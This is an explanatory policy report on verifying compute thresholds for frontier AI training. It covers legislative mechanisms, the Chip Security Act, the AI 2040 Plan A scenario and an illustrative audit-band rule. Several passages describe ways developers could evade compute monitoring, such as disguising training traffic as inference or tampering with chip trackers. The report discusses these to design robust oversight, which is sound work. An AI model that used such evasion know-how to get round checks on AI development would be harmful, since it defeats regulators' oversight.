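The test ban dispute suggests that regulators should worry more about bias than about random error. An auditor who assumes the wrong number format will misestimate compute in the same direction on every run, so averaging a hundred reports won't remove the error.

A joint experiment could reveal such errors quickly. A regulator and a developer, or two rival states, could train a small model together, calculate the number of training operations from its code, and compare that number with estimates from power meters and job logs. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s at Llama's utilization.

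However, the results would go out of date. The rock under Kazakhstan barely changes, so a calibration from 1988 would still be useful years later. A compute calibration may hold only for one chip type, number format and software version, and the experimenters would have to repeat it whenever one of these changed. A small test might also miss errors that appear only on tens of thousands of chips.

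#### Much less time

The Additional Protocol was adopted six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If algorithms improved threefold a year for that long, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using only about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspection right designed for the original threshold would then take effect far too late. The test ban treaty entered into force sixteen years after it was signed, which is longer than compute thresholds have existed.

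#### Companies as the inspected party

Nuclear inspectors also deal with companies, many of which run reactors. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, countries such as Germany and Japan feared that inspections would raise their industries' costs and expose trade secrets. The United States offered to accept inspections at home, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require them, and the offer was critical to winning those countries over. A government that wants foreign AI companies to open their data centers to inspectors could similarly offer to allow inspections of data centers in its own country.

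A national regulator has an advantage over the IAEA. North Korea could refuse a special inspection and threaten to leave the treaty, but a company that wants to keep selling in a country has to obey its laws. The legislature can also give inspectors new rights without each company's consent. However, companies can lobby against such a law, and some could move their training abroad.

Financial regulation may be the better precedent for finding violations inside companies. Wasil and colleagues describe a US program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three insiders revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. If California's law offered the same share of its $1 million maximum fine, an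 engineer who reported an undeclared training run would receive at most $300,000, perhaps less than the engineer would lose by leaving the company.

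## How can a compute rule be written so that it changes with the tools?

A compute rule can keep up with the tools if lawmakers decide in advance who will test them, how often, and what will follow from the results. Scholars call this planned adaptive regulation. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. EPA set its first standard for fine particles in 1997 and tightened it in 2006, 2012 and 2024. Those changes came six to twelve years apart, so requiring reviews does not guarantee timely changes.

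### The legal means

| Means | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Technological change, such as better algorithms or chips | Not to change the 10^25 threshold |
| California's yearly review | The Department of Technology recommends, the Legislature decides | About a year or more | Research, technical standards and outside comments | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
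| Agency rulemaking | The agency, within its legal powers | Days to years | The agency's own record | Yes, for remote access to chips |
| Technical annex to a treaty | The member states | About a year or more | An assessment by the treaty's staff | Yes, for chemical weapons |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by renewing the law or not | On a set date | None required | Yes, often |
| Trigger fixed in advance | Lawmakers or an agency once, then a measurement | Almost at once | The measurement | Yes, for power plants |

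Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that any threshold should come with such a mechanism. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 42 percent in six months, so even this procedure is slow.

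Article 53(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that set binding methods for measuring compute, which it currently describes only in guidelines. But a delegated act can't give officials the right to enter a data center. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to do that, so the EU can change its compute threshold more easily than its means of checking whether a model exceeds it.

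Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. Among other factors, it must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify which models the law covers. Only the Legislature can act on the advice. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change recommended now would probably apply from 2028. A draft federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

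An agency can move quickly when it has political support. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule long delayed and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. By contrast, BIS's 2024 proposal on quarterly compute reports never became a final rule. Speed also makes a rule less predictable, because BIS will review license applications case by case and has not stated what factors it will consider.

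States can put a treaty's technical details in an annex that they can change without ratifying the treaty again. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals this way. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type the lists did not include. That October, three countries proposed adding such agents. The members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. It was the first change to the lists since the treaty entered into force in 1997. An annex of approved verification tools for compute would need a much faster procedure.

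A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This makes them review the rule, but it can also end a check that is still needed. In July 2023, Congress let a program for securing high-risk chemical plants expire, and the government lost its authority under that program to inspect them. The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which lasts for five years from August 2024 and then continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. That default suits verification better because the check continues even if lawmakers are slow to act.

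EPA's rule on power plant emissions uses a fixed trigger to set how often monitors are tested, based on their accuracy. Plants normally compare their sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide monitors with a reference method twice a year, but a monitor with a relative accuracy of 7.5 percent or better needs only one such test a year. Fist and colleagues propose a risk threshold for automated research, which would be a fixed trigger for AI. No compute law in force has a trigger based on how well its verification tools work.

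### A rule tied to what is feasible

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, comes closer. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

The bill allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The options include inspections of the customer's site, sworn company statements and location signals from the chip, according to Infobae. This choice means the rule could still work if one method failed. But a sworn statement is not independently checked, so Commerce would have to decide whether it meets the bill's requirement for "reliable verification".

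Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the act becomes law. That wording ties the standard to the techniques available on that date. If a better location test became ready six months later, Commerce could require it only through a slower second stage, in which Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be required until December 2030.

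The bill's first version, from May 2025, gave Commerce only 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment. It also said that Commerce "shall" require the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, which the later text changed to "may". Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines.

A useful provision would require Commerce to issue a rule on failed checks within a year. The rule would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. A missing signal would therefore count as a warning, and an exporter couldn't satisfy the rule with a tracker that had stopped working.

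Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced.

#### Could Nvidia do it?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. According to Infobae's summary, Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical conversations that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment.

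Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he supports the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025, the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and told Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track chips for government audits.

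So tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate. Neither Foster nor the industry association has pointed to a test that shows whether it works against a smuggler who tampers with the software. The word "feasible" could refer to either kind of customer. Lawmakers could avoid much of this argument by specifying the attacks a mechanism must withstand and the detection probability it must reach.

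#### Its place in the defense bill

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House's version of that bill had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset then strengthened support for such provisions in both parties.

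According to Eastland's sources, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final package, and the text had changed little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final version, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but its deadlines and the wording on feasibility could still differ from the March text.

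### More computing as more can be verified

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, applies a staged approach to all frontier AI. Its "Plan A", which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, is an agreement between the United States and China that the rest of the world joins. What the countries may do with their chips depends on what they can verify:

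1. Both countries declare their chips and trace any others through sales records. They then move them to data centers that the other side can audit.
2. All new training stops. Data centers may keep running existing models, under checks that confirm they are only doing inference.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes in monitored data centers. Companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not the weights.
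4. The two countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human experts to work on safety.

The order in which the rule changes depends on which tools are ready first, and checks on inference should be ready before checks on training. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that neither is ready now. A treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the data centers could turn back on once better tools were available. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary monitoring technology to take one to two years.

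The share of missing chips that is acceptable depends on what a rule is meant to prevent. Plan A would go ahead without perfect verification. It estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. For every million H100s, that would leave 15,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 190 days at Llama's utilization. The agreement therefore could not reliably enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its aim is to prevent a secret project from reaching superintelligence, which Plan A calculates would take more than a decade on the hidden chips.

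*AI 2040 Plan A* would also let both countries build more data centers during the agreement. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks this makes sense only if scaling quickly has large benefits, verification is reliable, and each side can count on the chips being destroyed if the agreement collapses. To meet the last condition, the plan would put each country's new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, such as China's in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, the owner would destroy the chips rather than let its rival take them.

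Plan A accepts that it would become riskier, slower and more expensive if research on verification goes slowly. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference checks. Those checks could support a pause, but training verification would be needed to let some training continue under agreed limits. Without it, a pause planned as a short stage could last until one side gave up on it.

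Plan A is less clear about who would approve each step. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but has no actual decision procedures. This is a serious gap in a staged agreement, because if American engineers think a training check is good enough and Chinese engineers don't, the two governments need a way to settle whether training may resume.

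### An example rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has proposed it. It shows how using published test results could avoid the need for a new negotiation each time the tools change. It covers 40 companies and only one type of violation, an undeclared training run at a known data center. Hidden data centers would need their own tests.

Each year, an independent body runs 200 disguised training jobs and 300 honest workloads on a test cluster. Auditors examine them without knowing which are which, and the results give the detection probability, *d*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*. To allow for luck, the rule uses cautious values, taking the lower 95 percent confidence limit for *d* and the upper one for *f*. The score is the difference:

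S = d(low) − f(high)

| Score | Companies audited a year | What the auditor receives | New training runs above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 5 (12.5%) | Itemized totals and the tool's pass-or-fail results | May start after notice to the regulator |
| 0.30 to below 0.60 | 10 (25%) | Also job logs and meter readings | May start once an auditor has checked the plan |
| 0.10 to below 0.30 | 30 (75%) | Also code and snapshots for selected jobs | Allowed only with inspectors on site |
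| Below 0.10 (fallback) | 40 (100%) | Also chip counts and sealed meters at every site | None until the tool passes a new test |

The audit rates assume the $100 million gain and $1.5 billion penalty from the earlier example. At the lower edge of each of the top three bands, the audit rate times the score is 7.5 percent, just above the 6.7 percent needed for deterrence. Public disclosure stays the same in every band. The regulator publishes the score, the audit rate and the number of violations found.

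A lower score moves companies to a stricter band of duties within 30 days, but a higher score must be repeated the next year before they move to a looser one. Companies can leave the fallback after the tool passes once. The testers also repeat the test whenever a new generation of chips enters use or someone discovers a new disguise, because the next yearly test could come long after the tool stopped working.

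#### A better tool arrives

Suppose the auditors catch 90 of the 200 disguised jobs in the first year and raise 6 false alarms. The cautious values are about 0.39 for *d* and 0.04 for *f*, so the score is 0.35, and the regulator audits 10 companies. A violator can expect to lose about $131 million more than an honest company, which is enough to deter a violation worth $100 million.

The next year, auditors get a tool that compares network traffic with declared jobs. They catch 160 disguised jobs with the same number of false alarms as before, and the score rises to 0.71. The regulator still audits 10 companies, because nobody yet knows whether the result will last. When the third year's test confirms the result, the regulator audits only five, and companies no longer have to open their job logs in a routine audit. The expected loss for a violator is about $133 million, almost the same as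 before.

If a thorough audit costs $4 million, the change saves $20 million a year. The tests would cost much less if each job used 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. All 500 jobs would then cost $3.5 million, excluding staff. The testers would still need a few larger jobs to check the tool at full scale, which would add to the cost.

#### The tool stops working

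In the fourth year, companies switch to new chips, and an attacker finds a way to make training traffic look like inference. In a repeat test, auditors catch only 30 disguised jobs and raise 12 false alarms. The cautious values are 0.11 and 0.06, which gives a score of 0.05. Even if the regulator audited all 40 companies, a violator would expect to lose only $75 million more than an honest company, which is less than it would gain by breaking the rule.

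The fallback rules therefore take effect. Companies may finish runs they have already declared if inspectors are on site, and may keep serving customers, but they can't start a new run above 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors count chips and install sealed power meters, neither of which depends on the tool that failed. The records companies kept before the failure also remain available.

Three months later, engineers have adapted the tool. It now catches 60 of the 200 jobs with 6 false alarms, for a score of 0.21. Companies may start new runs again if inspectors are present, and the regulator audits companies at a rate of 30 a year. Without bands fixed in advance, officials would have had to notice the failure, draft an emergency rule and defend it while companies were starting runs that nobody could check.

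A good test can't correct a wrong assumption about the gain from a violation. In the example, if a violation were worth $500 million instead of $100 million, no audit rate in the table would deter it at the lower edge of that rate's band. An agency should therefore be able to revise the assumed gain and the bands after public comment, perhaps every two years. The compute threshold needs separate revision, because better algorithms can let developers do more below 10^26 FLOP even if a tool's score doesn't change.

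### Objections and replies

Companies might capture the process, since they have more technical staff than regulators and a lot of money at stake. Eastland reports that Nvidia led lobbying in 2025 to remove another chip bill from the defense package. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that a few companies could misuse. Fixed bands leave officials less discretion than the word "may" does in the Chip Security Act, but companies could then lobby over the test itself, for example by arguing that a difficult disguise is unrealistic. Publishing the test jobs afterward and letting outside researchers propose new ones would make such lobbying harder but would not prevent it.

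#### Duties that change too often

Developers order chips and plan large runs long in advance, so they need to know which rules will apply. A sudden change could delay their models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. BIS softened its rule by giving some existing data center operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

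The example rule delays looser duties for a year so that companies don't dismantle controls they may soon need again. It can't delay stricter duties the same way when a tool fails, because a company with 100,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP during even a 90-day transition. The rule could instead exempt companies that already have a second, independently tested check from the stricter duties, which would give companies that value stability a reason to pay for a backup.

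#### Who does the measuring?

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that nobody has begun adversarial tests of checks that rerun a developer's computations. Lucid wants to install a complete system in a commercial-grade data center and pay a skilled team to try to break it, all within 18 months. This test would produce much of the evidence the example rule needs. However, an organization that develops verification tools has an interest in their success, so it should not also score them.

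One solution is to have different people build the tool, attack it and calculate the result, and to pay the attackers for each disguise that works. If two testing teams disagree, the regulator can use the lower score until they find out why. Between rival states, each side would need to bring its own attackers.

Some disputes will be about political judgments rather than measurement. In the test ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Setting the edges of the bands takes the same kind of judgment, so a legislature should do it openly, and the testers should report only how well the tools work.

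#### Reasons to hold back better tools

A rule that requires whatever is feasible gives companies a reason to claim that very little is feasible. A chip maker that develops a secure location test may have to install it at its own expense and lose sales to customers who dislike it, and it can avoid both by not finishing the work. This incentive would be a problem under the Chip Security Act even if the industry's doubts were sincere, because Commerce depends partly on chip makers for information about their own products.

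The example rule reverses the incentive for AI developers, who get fewer audits and easier approval when tools improve. They might press testers to overrate a weak tool, so the testers who attack it need to be independent. Chip makers would still bear costs without getting most of the benefit. Governments could pay for the research, promise to buy the first working systems, or let an outside laboratory decide what is feasible. An inspectorate may also resist a tool that would shrink its staff, so its budget shouldn't depend on the number of audits.

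#### Access that outlasts its purpose

Emergency powers can become permanent. Inspectors who enter every data center during a fallback may find their access useful for other investigations and want to keep it. Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license before operating. This could stop smuggled chips from working, but a later government could use it to shut down a company for political reasons.

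In the example rule, the additional access ends when the tool passes a new test, without an official having to agree. An expiry date alone would be worse, because the access might end while the tool was still broken. Ending access doesn't deal with the data inspectors have already collected. War on the Rocks warns that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets observers learn more incidentally. Detailed power readings that reveal little about a model today could reveal much more in five years.

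Deleting the data, however, could make later verification harder. Rehman wants the government to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip because it could help verify a future treaty. The Chip Security Act would make keeping this record optional. A sensible compromise would be to keep the chip inventory, which reveals little about how a model works, and delete detailed power readings and copies of code once the period for contesting an audit has ended.
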